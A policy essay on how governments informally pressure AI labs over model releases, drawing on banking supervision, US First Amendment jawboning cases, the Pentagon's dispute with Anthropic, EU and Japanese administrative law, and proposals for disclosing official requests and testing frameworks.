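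Late warnings are a bigger danger in AI than in banking, because the labs move faster. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months on one agreement, longer than OpenAI took to release its last three major models. The bank's examiners could have escalated. But when UK AISI was still breaking Fable 5's safeguards as Anthropic released the model, it could escalate only by publishing its findings or telling ministers.

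The FDIC's pause letters combined a confidential request with an open-ended review, and the FDIC had most of the leverage. Any government tester could repeat that mistake by asking a lab to wait until the government is satisfied, even if the risk is real. Asking the lab to wait two weeks for a named test would be better, because the lab can check that request and it expires. CAISI's agreements are not known to rule out open-ended requests. METR could do little damage with one, because a lab that lost patience could release the model.

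The euro crisis suggests that the labs most exposed to government would give in first. The banks that bought the most government debt when it was needed were those with the most to gain or lose from the government. A small lab that depends on federal contracts, or one about to sell shares to the public, may accept a weak request that a richer lab would refuse. Yet the richest labs usually have the most capable models, so an evaluator that counted agreements as successes could end up with the most influence over the labs that pose the least danger.

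New AI evaluators are also more vulnerable than bank supervisors to the backlash that follows a misuse of pressure. The new American limits on bank examiners apply to well-founded warnings about cash and lending as well as to requests like the one the FDIC made about crypto. But the FDIC still has its statute, its examiners and its power to end a bank's deposit insurance, whereas a government could close CAISI or UK AISI without passing a law.

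## Where the law draws the line between persuasion and coercion

Few laws forbid officials from making requests. In the United States, the main limit on informal pressure is the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting free speech. Officials may try to persuade a private firm to drop someone's speech, but they may not coerce the firm into doing so. Courts developed this distinction in cases about books, billboards, insurance and social media, and it is uncertain how far it applies to the release of an AI model.

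### The Rhode Island book lists

The Supreme Court drew the line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes the case in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026). A Rhode Island commission on juvenile delinquency sent booksellers a list of 106 books and magazines it considered unsuitable for minors. It thanked them for their cooperation in removing the titles and mentioned that the police had the same list. Officers then visited some shops to ask what the owners had done. Rhode Island's highest court reasoned that booksellers were free to ignore the commission because it could not prosecute anyone.

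The US Supreme Court called that view naive, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The justices considered what the commission was trying to do and how booksellers would understand it, as well as its formal powers. They still allowed officials to help a firm obey the law if that was genuinely their aim.

The Court did not decide another case of this kind for six decades, and lower courts devised their own tests. Several appeals courts settled on four factors, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024): the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to harmful consequences.

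An official can fail this test without having direct power over the recipient. *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes a 2003 case about a New York borough president who wanted a billboard company to take down a church's controversial sign. He wrote to the company on official letterhead, told it to contact his legal counsel and pointed out how much it earned from billboards in his borough. The court found that this could amount to an implicit threat.

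### Pressure on the NRA's insurers

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on a speaker's business partners. In 2017 New York's financial regulator, run by Maria Vullo, began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Some policies covered criminal uses of a gun, and the NRA later conceded that the programmes were illegal. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The NRA alleges that she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. That April she sent insurers and banks guidance letters encouraging them to review the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA.

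The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if the NRA could prove it, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA as forcefully as she liked and urge others to avoid it, but she could not say things that a firm would reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. An offer of leniency could be as coercive as a threat. The justices called the four factors helpful but declined to make them a rigid test.

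Lakier thinks *Vullo* set a categorical rule that officials break the law whenever they intentionally use threats or promises to suppress speech, even if the threat is mild or fails. Some lower courts had required much more, such as the Ninth Circuit, which required a threat strong enough to overwhelm the targeted firm. But Lakier accepts that judges could read *Vullo* narrowly, because the opinion stays close to its facts and the Court denied that it was breaking new ground.

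### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Four weeks later, the Supreme Court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users complained that the White House, the FBI and health officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether anyone had coerced the platforms. Users had to show that particular officials had caused a platform to restrict their own posts, not just that the pressure had made removals more likely. To get an injunction, they also had to show that the pressure would probably continue.

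Lakier argues that a platform would not face the same hurdle, because an official's threat injures a firm even if the firm refuses to comply. But the platforms did not sue. A researcher who loses access to an AI model after officials call the lab would be in the same position as the users, and would probably know even less than they did about the officials' contact with the company.

### How the NRA won and got nothing

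After the Supreme Court's ruling, the NRA's case went back to the Second Circuit. A trial judge had already dismissed its claims against the state regulator and the governor, which left a claim against Vullo personally. Qualified immunity protects officials from such claims unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

On 17 July 2025 the Second Circuit ruled that Vullo had immunity. The judges reasoned that by 2018 the law clearly barred officials from coercing speakers or firms that carry other people's speech, such as booksellers and billboard companies. But they found that no earlier case had clearly extended this to a speaker's insurers, whose business is not expressive. The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The NRA got no damages and no trial, although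 all nine justices had earlier agreed that it had described a violation of its rights.

William Brewer, whose firm represented the NRA, warned in Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* (2026) that this approach rewards officials who find new ways to evade the Constitution. The Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* similarly criticises requiring an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Vullo's department had found real violations, and she could have believed she was enforcing the law, but that is a poor excuse for the alleged offer to overlook unrelated violations. An official who tried the same thing today would probably have a weaker immunity defence, because the 2024 decision has settled the point.

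AI labs have more to fear from federal officials than from state officials, and weaker remedies against them. Congress lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but Lakier points out that it has never passed an equivalent law for federal officials. A lab could ask a judge to stop the pressure, but a two-week delay would probably be over before the judge ruled. Lakier wants Congress to allow damages against federal officials and to narrow their discretion. She also supports laws requiring disclosure of officials' informal contacts with companies.

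### Television and the FCC

The FCC's dealings with American broadcasters, which it licenses, show how pressure works when a regulator has obvious power over a firm. In the mid-1970s its chairman, Richard Wiley, wanted the television networks to keep sex and violence out of early-evening programmes. He suggested that the FCC might hold a hearing the networks would not like, or adopt rules that tied licence renewals more closely to what stations broadcast. The networks adopted a "family viewing" policy.

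Television writers sued, and network executives testified that the decision had been theirs alone. A federal judge in California did not believe the executives and ruled in 1976 that the FCC had acted unconstitutionally. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 1979 so that the FCC, which the writers had accused of coercion, could consider the complaint first.

In September 2025 another FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr told a podcaster that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and said there would be more work for the FCC if companies did not act. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval for a merger, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. ABC brought the show back six days later, after a public outcry, and did not sue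 Carr.

Carr denied threatening ABC's licences. Three of the four factors still point towards coercion, because he had direct authority, used menacing language and mentioned consequences. The fourth, whether the broadcasters perceived a threat, is harder to establish because Nexstar said it found Kimmel's remarks offensive.

### Applying the four factors to a delayed model

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so METR can urge a lab to delay a model as forcefully as it likes. CAISI is part of the government, so a court could apply the four factors to its requests. The table compares two versions of a call asking a lab to wait two weeks.

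| Factor | CAISI asks for time to finish a test | CAISI adds that the export control office is interested |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Polite and specific | Polite but ominous |
| Regulatory authority | None of its own, though its parent department controls exports | The same, but the official has now invoked it |
| Perceived threat | Depends on what the lab has seen happen to others | Likely |
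| Mention of consequences | None | Implied |

The plain request is probably persuasion. But after the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, a lab could reasonably take it as a threat, and judges consider the context. Courts would have to be careful with this argument, because if a government's past severity made every later request coercive, CAISI could hardly tell a lab about a dangerous flaw. The second call looks a lot like the borough president's letter.

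Courts disagree about how to treat officials who have influence but little power. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Senator Elizabeth Warren had coerced Amazon by criticising its promotion of a book about Covid-19, partly because a senator acting alone could not use government power against the company. Lakier considers this too categorical and thinks judges should ask what the particular official could bring about. A case about CAISI would be a good test of the two views.

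Suppose instead that CAISI threatened to publish an embarrassing finding unless the lab waited. Judges have hesitated to treat threats of bad publicity as coercion, because officials need to be free to criticise companies. Lakier would let officials criticise companies but not offer to hold back criticism in exchange for compliance. She cites an Illinois sheriff who wanted credit card companies to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site. His staff told Visa that the tone of his press conference would "change considerably" if the company cut ties with Backpage. A federal appeals court ruled against the sheriff in 2015, but based its decision on his hints of prosecution. Lakier's distinction is sensible for AI testers too. A public institute should publish a finding if the public ought to know it, and should not use it to bargain.

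### Whether releasing a model is speech

To win, a lab would have to prove more than coercion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in *Vullo* that courts must also work out how the coercion violated someone's freedom of speech. An official who coerces a factory into redesigning a machine may be breaking another law but probably isn't violating the First Amendment.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Labs can point to appeals court decisions from 2000 and 2001, in cases about encryption and DVD copying, that treated computer code as speech. They can also argue that training a model to answer in a particular way resembles editing. But the 2001 decision gave less protection to what code does than to what it expresses. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

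Even if releasing a model is speech, the reason officials ask for a delay matters. Officials who want time to test whether a model can break into networks are worried about what it does, not the ideas it expresses. A lab would have a much better case if officials asked it to change how the model discusses immigration or the president.

### Why firms seldom sue

The plaintiffs in the cases above were rarely the firms that officials pressured. Television writers sued over the family viewing policy, the NRA over the pressure on its insurers, and Backpage over the pressure on credit card companies. Lakier explains that regulators can hold up mergers, open investigations and make life difficult for firms in many other ways, so suing is often not worth the trouble, even for a firm that would win.

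How much the target loses by complying also matters. A bookseller or broadcaster loses little by dropping one title. Steel companies had more to lose when President Kennedy pressed them in 1962 to hold down prices, using the threat of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts. They gave in, but raised prices again within a year because the price of steel was central to their business. A lab that officials ask to wait two weeks is in roughly the bookseller's position, while one they ask to withdraw its main product is closer to that of the steel companies.

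Like the banks and drug companies in Parrillo's study, labs have continuing relationships with officials that a lawsuit could damage. Anthropic did sue the government in 2026, but only after the relationship had broken down and the government had moved from threats to formal penalties.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

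This was informal pressure with an explicit threat. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress has authorised such designations for certain purposes, so a court can check whether officials met the legal conditions. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

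| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law, known as Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
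| Failure to follow procedures first | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disputes over contract terms. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo written three days after the announcements on social media. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

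Lin's finding of retaliation relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the memo's author had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe he considered the company a saboteur.

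The appeals court in Washington interpreted a broader law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 act also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

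The difference between the two laws explains the disagreement over the definition, but it explains the disagreement over retaliation less well, because both designations came out of the same dispute in the same week. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. Lin's account of the officials' motives is more convincing, although the majority may be right that Congress wrote the 2018 act broadly.

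Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

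### What the rulings mean for a firm that refuses

Neither court gave a firm the right to keep a government customer after refusing that customer's terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The appeals court's ruling also lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but it does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could use the 2018 act against any of them, provided it also found a significant risk to national security. The act concerns products the government buys, though, so a lab would not fall under it merely because it declined CAISI's request to delay a public release.

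A firm that refuses publicly may be in a better legal position than one that refuses quietly. Anthropic's public statements were clearly protected speech, and they let Lin identify a motive for the punishment, though they also seem to have provoked it. Officials who learn from the case will probably write a careful memo first and post nothing, which would make retaliation much harder to prove.

Suing also protected Anthropic only partly. Lin suspended the penalties challenged in her court within 17 days of the lawsuit, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. When the government imposed export controls on its newest models in June, the company negotiated.

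### Which acts a court can review

A firm can also challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act without showing that they restricted its speech. It usually needs a "final agency action", which means that the agency has finished making its decision and that legal consequences follow from it. A phone call asking for two more weeks of testing would normally fail both parts. The agency is still deciding, and a lab that says no has broken no rule. (When the GAO found that the guidance on leveraged loans was a rule, it was deciding whether the regulators should have sent it to Congress, which is a separate matter.)

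Informality alone does not protect an agency. Lin held that Hegseth's order barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic was final, even though he announced it on X and the government conceded that he had no authority to impose it. Hegseth had called the decision final and made it effective immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly not hiring firms that disobeyed.

But Lin dismissed this kind of claim against five other agencies because the records did not show that they had made final decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access to Claude until it received further guidance. A tester who asks a lab to hold back a model until the government is satisfied has not made a final decision either, so open-ended requests like the FDIC's crypto letters may be the hardest to challenge.

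### Recommendations and guidelines in EU law

EU courts focus less on threats than on whether an act has binding legal effects. In 2014 the European Commission recommended ways for member states to protect people who gamble online. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul the recommendation because it thought the Commission was interfering in a matter for national governments. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused, since nobody can directly challenge a genuine recommendation, however influential. A binding measure that the Commission had merely labelled a recommendation would be open to challenge.

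The Court noted that a national court can also ask it whether any act of an EU institution is valid. French banks used this route in *FBF v ACPR* (2021). The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers, and the French supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would apply them. The French Banking Federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court held that the federation could not have challenged the guidelines directly, but it examined whether the authority had exceeded its powers and decided that it had not.

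The banks could do this because a national supervisor had adopted the guidelines. The Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models, so a lab that disagrees with its guidelines on the AI Act will often have no national decision to challenge. The lab would probably have to disregard the guidelines, wait for a formal decision such as a fine, and then argue in the EU courts that the Commission had misread the Act. National authorities will supervise most high-risk AI systems, so the makers of those systems could follow the banks' example more easily. Neither route helps a lab much after an informal phone call from the AI Office, because the call leaves no text for a court to examine.

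## Disclosure of requests, agreements and findings

Courts, legislators and rival labs can do little about informal pressure they never hear about, so most proposals for controlling it start with disclosure. A government could disclose that an official made a request, the terms on which a lab hands over a model, the standard that testers apply, or the testers' findings. In 2026 American officials withheld much of the information in all four categories, although their security reasons apply mainly to the standard and the findings.

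| What to disclose | Who gains | What could leak or be gamed | Do delay or redaction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an official made a request | Legislators, rival labs, and anyone the request harms | The existence of an unfixed flaw | Yes, a short delay is usually enough |
| The terms of a testing agreement | Other labs, and readers of the results | Prices and security arrangements | Redaction does, delay adds little |
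| The standard | Labs planning a release, especially small ones | Test questions, which labs could train on | Partly, if testers publish the criteria and withhold the questions |
| The results | Customers, defenders and other governments | Working attack methods | Yes for attack methods, but not for a score the lab would rather hide |

Attackers learned little from the news that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, since anyone could see that the company had restricted the launch. Disclosing a request about an unfixed flaw is more dangerous because it could prompt attackers to look for the flaw. Officials can delay disclosing such a request until the lab has fixed the flaw.

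Readers need to know the terms of the agreement between tester and lab to interpret a result. A report that found no problems means less if the tester had only three days, saw only the finished product or needed the lab's permission to publish.

Publishing a standard is riskier. In the 2000s the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies, published the full model behind its stress test. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government rescued them in 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) attributes this to a model that the regulator had left unchanged for years and an assumed fall in house prices that was too mild. The regulator had written the model into a formal rule, which made it slow to change. A published AI test would become unreliable much sooner, because labs could train on the questions.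 Testers can avoid most of this risk by publishing only what they measure and how bad a result must be before they act.

Drug regulation shows why a tester should publish its own results. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared what companies told the public with 61 letters in which the FDA declined to approve their drugs. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and the releases they did issue covered only 14% of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one release mentioned this. The FDA began publishing such letters in bulk in 2025. A lab that writes its own system card can leave out findings in the same way.

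But publishing findings can lead firms to avoid the test. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that hospitals operated on healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse. A lab could similarly keep its most worrying model away from a tester that publishes its findings.

### Japan's law on administrative guidance

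Japan has probably the most detailed law on informal requests. Its officials have long relied on *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance, which consists of non-binding requests and advice to particular firms. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metal refused, but gave way after the ministry threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal.

Japan's courts set some limits on informal pressure by officials before Parliament passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1993. Tokyo's government had held up a building permit while it urged a developer to settle with the neighbours. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officials could wait while the developer was cooperating voluntarily, but generally not once it had clearly refused. By 1990, American trade negotiators were also complaining that unwritten guidance put foreign firms at a disadvantage.

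| What the Act requires of officials | What it would mean if CAISI asked a lab to wait two weeks |
|---|---|
| Stay within the agency's remit and treat compliance as voluntary | CAISI would need a remit that covers release dates |
| Never treat a firm worse because it refused | The Commerce Department could not restrict a model to punish a refusal |
| Never hint at a licensing power that the agency lacks or does not intend to use | The caller could not idly mention the export control office |
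| When mentioning such a power, cite the law and explain how the case meets its conditions (since 2015) | The caller would have to explain how the export rules cover the model |
| State the purpose, the content and the person responsible | The lab would know which test was unfinished and who wanted it finished |
| Put spoken guidance in writing if the firm asks, unless this causes particular difficulty | The lab would have a document to show its lawyers |
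| Publish guidelines when giving several firms the same guidance, with a similar exception | The August testing framework would probably be public |

Since 2015, a firm has also been able to ask an agency to stop its guidance, but only if a statute provides for the guidance and it asks the firm to correct illegal conduct. The firm has to argue that the case does not meet the statute's conditions, and the agency that gave the guidance decides. A lab that officials had asked to delay a lawful release could not use this right. It would have to refuse and rely on the ban on retaliation.

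The Act mostly protects the firm that receives the guidance. An agency must give the firm a document on request but does not have to show it to anyone else, so an outsider in UK AISI's position in September 2026 would have learned nothing. The Act also does not cover guidance from local governments, which were responsible for the building dispute in Tokyo and many like it.

Evidence on how well the Act works is thin. For years after the Act, foreign business groups complained that firms seldom dared to ask for guidance in writing, as one would expect of firms that need a ministry's goodwill. Nobody can count the quiet requests that officials stopped making because of the Act. Two public cases suggest the uses and limits of openness.

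On 6 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima disaster began, Prime Minister Naoto Kan went on television to ask Chubu Electric to shut its Hamaoka nuclear plant. He cited an official estimate of an 87% chance of a major earthquake in the area within 30 years, and conceded that he had no legal power to order a shutdown. The company agreed three days later, and the reactors were still shut more than a decade afterwards. Making the request publicly did not make it easier to refuse, and may have made it harder, but it let voters know whom to hold responsible.

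In 2024 Japan's communications ministry twice gave written guidance to LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app Line, after a leak of about 510,000 records through its South Korean part-owner, Naver. The ministry asked LY to review its capital ties with Naver, and published the guidance. South Koreans accused Japan of trying to force a sale, which the ministry denied. LY reported in July that a change of ownership would be difficult in the short term, and the ministry accepted the report. Because the guidance was public, people outside the company could contest the request, and the ministry seems to have softened it.

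### What the United States withheld in 2026

American officials announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House ordered the removal while finishing the executive order on frontier models. Journalists had already covered the agreements, so the removal did not hide them from foreign governments or rival labs.

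In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its work within the government. The security argument has some merit, because agencies that work with secret intelligence can't publish as freely as a civilian centre. But some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve the centre's power.

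Officials finished the voluntary testing framework on 1 August. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they classified the benchmarks and thresholds but did not publish even the framework itself, which was unclassified. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and submitted edits in late July.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, and that a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are close to launch. During the review of up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, and the lab's own employees reportedly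 have only limited access to them. The limit on employee access would interest anyone worried about labs using unreleased models internally, and publishing it seems unlikely to help an attacker.

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation process needed protection, according to TechRadar. This is a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a hostile state could learn from the thresholds which abilities worry American officials, and a lab could tune a model to score just below them. But neither danger justifies hiding a document that the government chose not to classify. The government could safely tell other labs which agencies take part, how long they have and what happens when a lab disagrees with them.

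### Who objected

Senators from both parties complained. Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the reported halt to CAISI's publications in a June letter (Budd, 2026). In August five Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model a security risk, what law its export orders relied on, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable American rules would drive customers to Chinese models (Gioino, 2026). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that unpredictability made things worse but thought customers were moving mainly because Chinese models were cheaper and easier to adapt.

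Smaller labs and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a more direct grievance. The framework reportedly leaves open-weight models out, but even companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. These companies might benefit from having fewer obligations than the large labs, but they might also lose customers who want a model the government has reviewed. The largest labs had a chance to edit the text, while small developers can't plan for either outcome without seeing it.

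More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that two Washington non-profits, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the group. The group mainly argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. Secrecy also makes it harder to check the government's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy non-profit, pointed out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

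Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against abuses of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies for it on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November.

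CAISI was still not publishing its research on 8 November, according to the Associated Press, and there was no sign of the framework by early December. The White House did publish milestones for its separate accord with the labs on 3 December. In the same statement, officials repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA). That assessment may well be right, but without the method or the evidence, a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption has to take it on trust.

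### Contact logs and the JAWBONE Act

A contact log records who in government spoke to a company, when, and what they asked for. British ministers already publish quarterly lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but the entries often give the purpose in only a few words, and the lists don't cover calls from UK AISI's testers.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a much fuller log in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would cover spoken and written communications from federal officials to broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers about content their services carry or produce. Agencies would send new entries to a central portal at least every 120 days. The White House science office would publish a searchable summary of each entry, identifying every express or implied request. The office could redact sensitive details if it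 gave the legal reason, but would have to restore them once that reason no longer applied. Senior members of two congressional committees would see the full record. NIST, CAISI's parent, would write the standards for keeping the logs, and each agency's inspector general would audit compliance every two years.

The bill would also let people sue federal agencies and officials for coercing a company into changing or removing lawful expression. This would fill the gap in damages claims against federal officials that Lakier identified. A judge could give the plaintiff up to 30 days to obtain evidence, with one possible extension, before deciding a government request to dismiss the case for lack of standing or a valid claim. That could help people like the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who struggled to prove what officials had caused. When deciding whether an official coerced a company, judges would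 consider whether the request was private and whether the official said it had no legal force, so officials would have a reason, as in Japan, to make clear that a firm may refuse.

The log might miss the requests that matter most in frontier AI. It excludes properly classified information, and the government has classified much of its model testing. The inspectors general would check whether agencies were leaving out entries improperly, which is some protection against officials who classify a call to keep it off the list. The log also covers only communications about expression. A request to delay a model because it can break into networks may not count, though a request to limit who can use a chatbot comes closer to counting. And 120 days is too late for a lab or its customers to contest a two-week delay, though soon enough for Congress to ask about it.

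Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, feared instead that the bill would cover too much. Her example was an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill exempts investigations and law enforcement, but no federal AI law would apply to that request, so she thought the employee could be sued. Cruz disagreed, and the text supports him on a plain request because it bans only coercion. But it defines coercion to include implying "the possibility" of unfavourable action, and an employee of a department that funds or regulates the company might reasonably worry that a request would be taken that way.

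Cantwell's amendment, which would have removed the portal and the references to AI providers, failed 15 to 13. According to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), the committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September, and Cruz promised to keep working with Cantwell on how it applies to AI. No full Senate vote has been reported since then. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) endorses the bill but stresses that officials must stay free to share information and respond to emergencies.

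### Reports by labs, and secret annexes

Labs could also report the requests they receive. Technology companies have published counts of government demands for user data since 2010. After 2014 the US government let them report secret national security demands, with a delay and in broad bands such as 0 to 999. Bands that broad would be useless for requests about model releases, because a lab probably gets only a handful a year. A useful entry would include the name of the body that asked, what it wanted and what the lab did. Labs have a reason to stay quiet about an official who can hurt them, so their reports would work best as a check on a government log. A request that appeared in only one of the two would be worth asking about.

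The government could publish the standard's method and put the sensitive details in a classified annex, much as Tillipman proposed for covered frontier models. American officials already do something similar when they discover a software flaw and have to choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping it for spying. The rules for that choice were secret for years, until a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, forced the government to release a redacted version. In 2017 the White House published a charter that names the agencies involved and lists what they must weigh, but decisions about individual flaws stay secret. Outsiders can't check whether officials choose well, but they can criticise the criteria, and a software company knows which agencies might be deciding about its product.

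### Whether disclosure makes labs less candid

The most serious objection to disclosure is that labs will tell evaluators less. No law guarantees UK AISI access, so it depends on labs' goodwill, and a lab might stop sharing its monitoring system's reasoning if it expected that reasoning to be reported in the press.

Some of the best evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from central banking. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman, despite the long delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared more thoroughly, and judged that the second effect was probably stronger. Both studies concern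 the publication of deliberations, however, whereas an evaluator can publish its findings without publishing its conversations with a lab's engineers.

Aviation has kept the collection of safety reports separate from enforcement for half a century. The US aviation regulator set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots distrusted a body that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and has received more than 2 million reports. AI evaluators can copy this only in part, because there are so few frontier labs that a description of a model's abilities may be enough to identify the lab.

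Disclosure may also deter people from taking part. In a randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (2010) told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. Their reviews were no worse, but they took longer to write. More than half of the people invited to join the trial declined, perhaps partly because of the publicity. For a tester that relies on volunteers, refusals may therefore be a greater risk than evasive answers.

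So far the labs' behaviour only weakly supports the objection. Six weeks after UK AISI published unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, OpenAI gave the institute its next model before launch. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 after UK AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done in its tests, but the American request is a more likely reason. CAISI has published no assessments on its own site since June, and there is no public sign that labs have given it better access in return. The comparison is imperfect, since several of CAISI's best-known reports concerned Chinese models and gave American labs little to resent.

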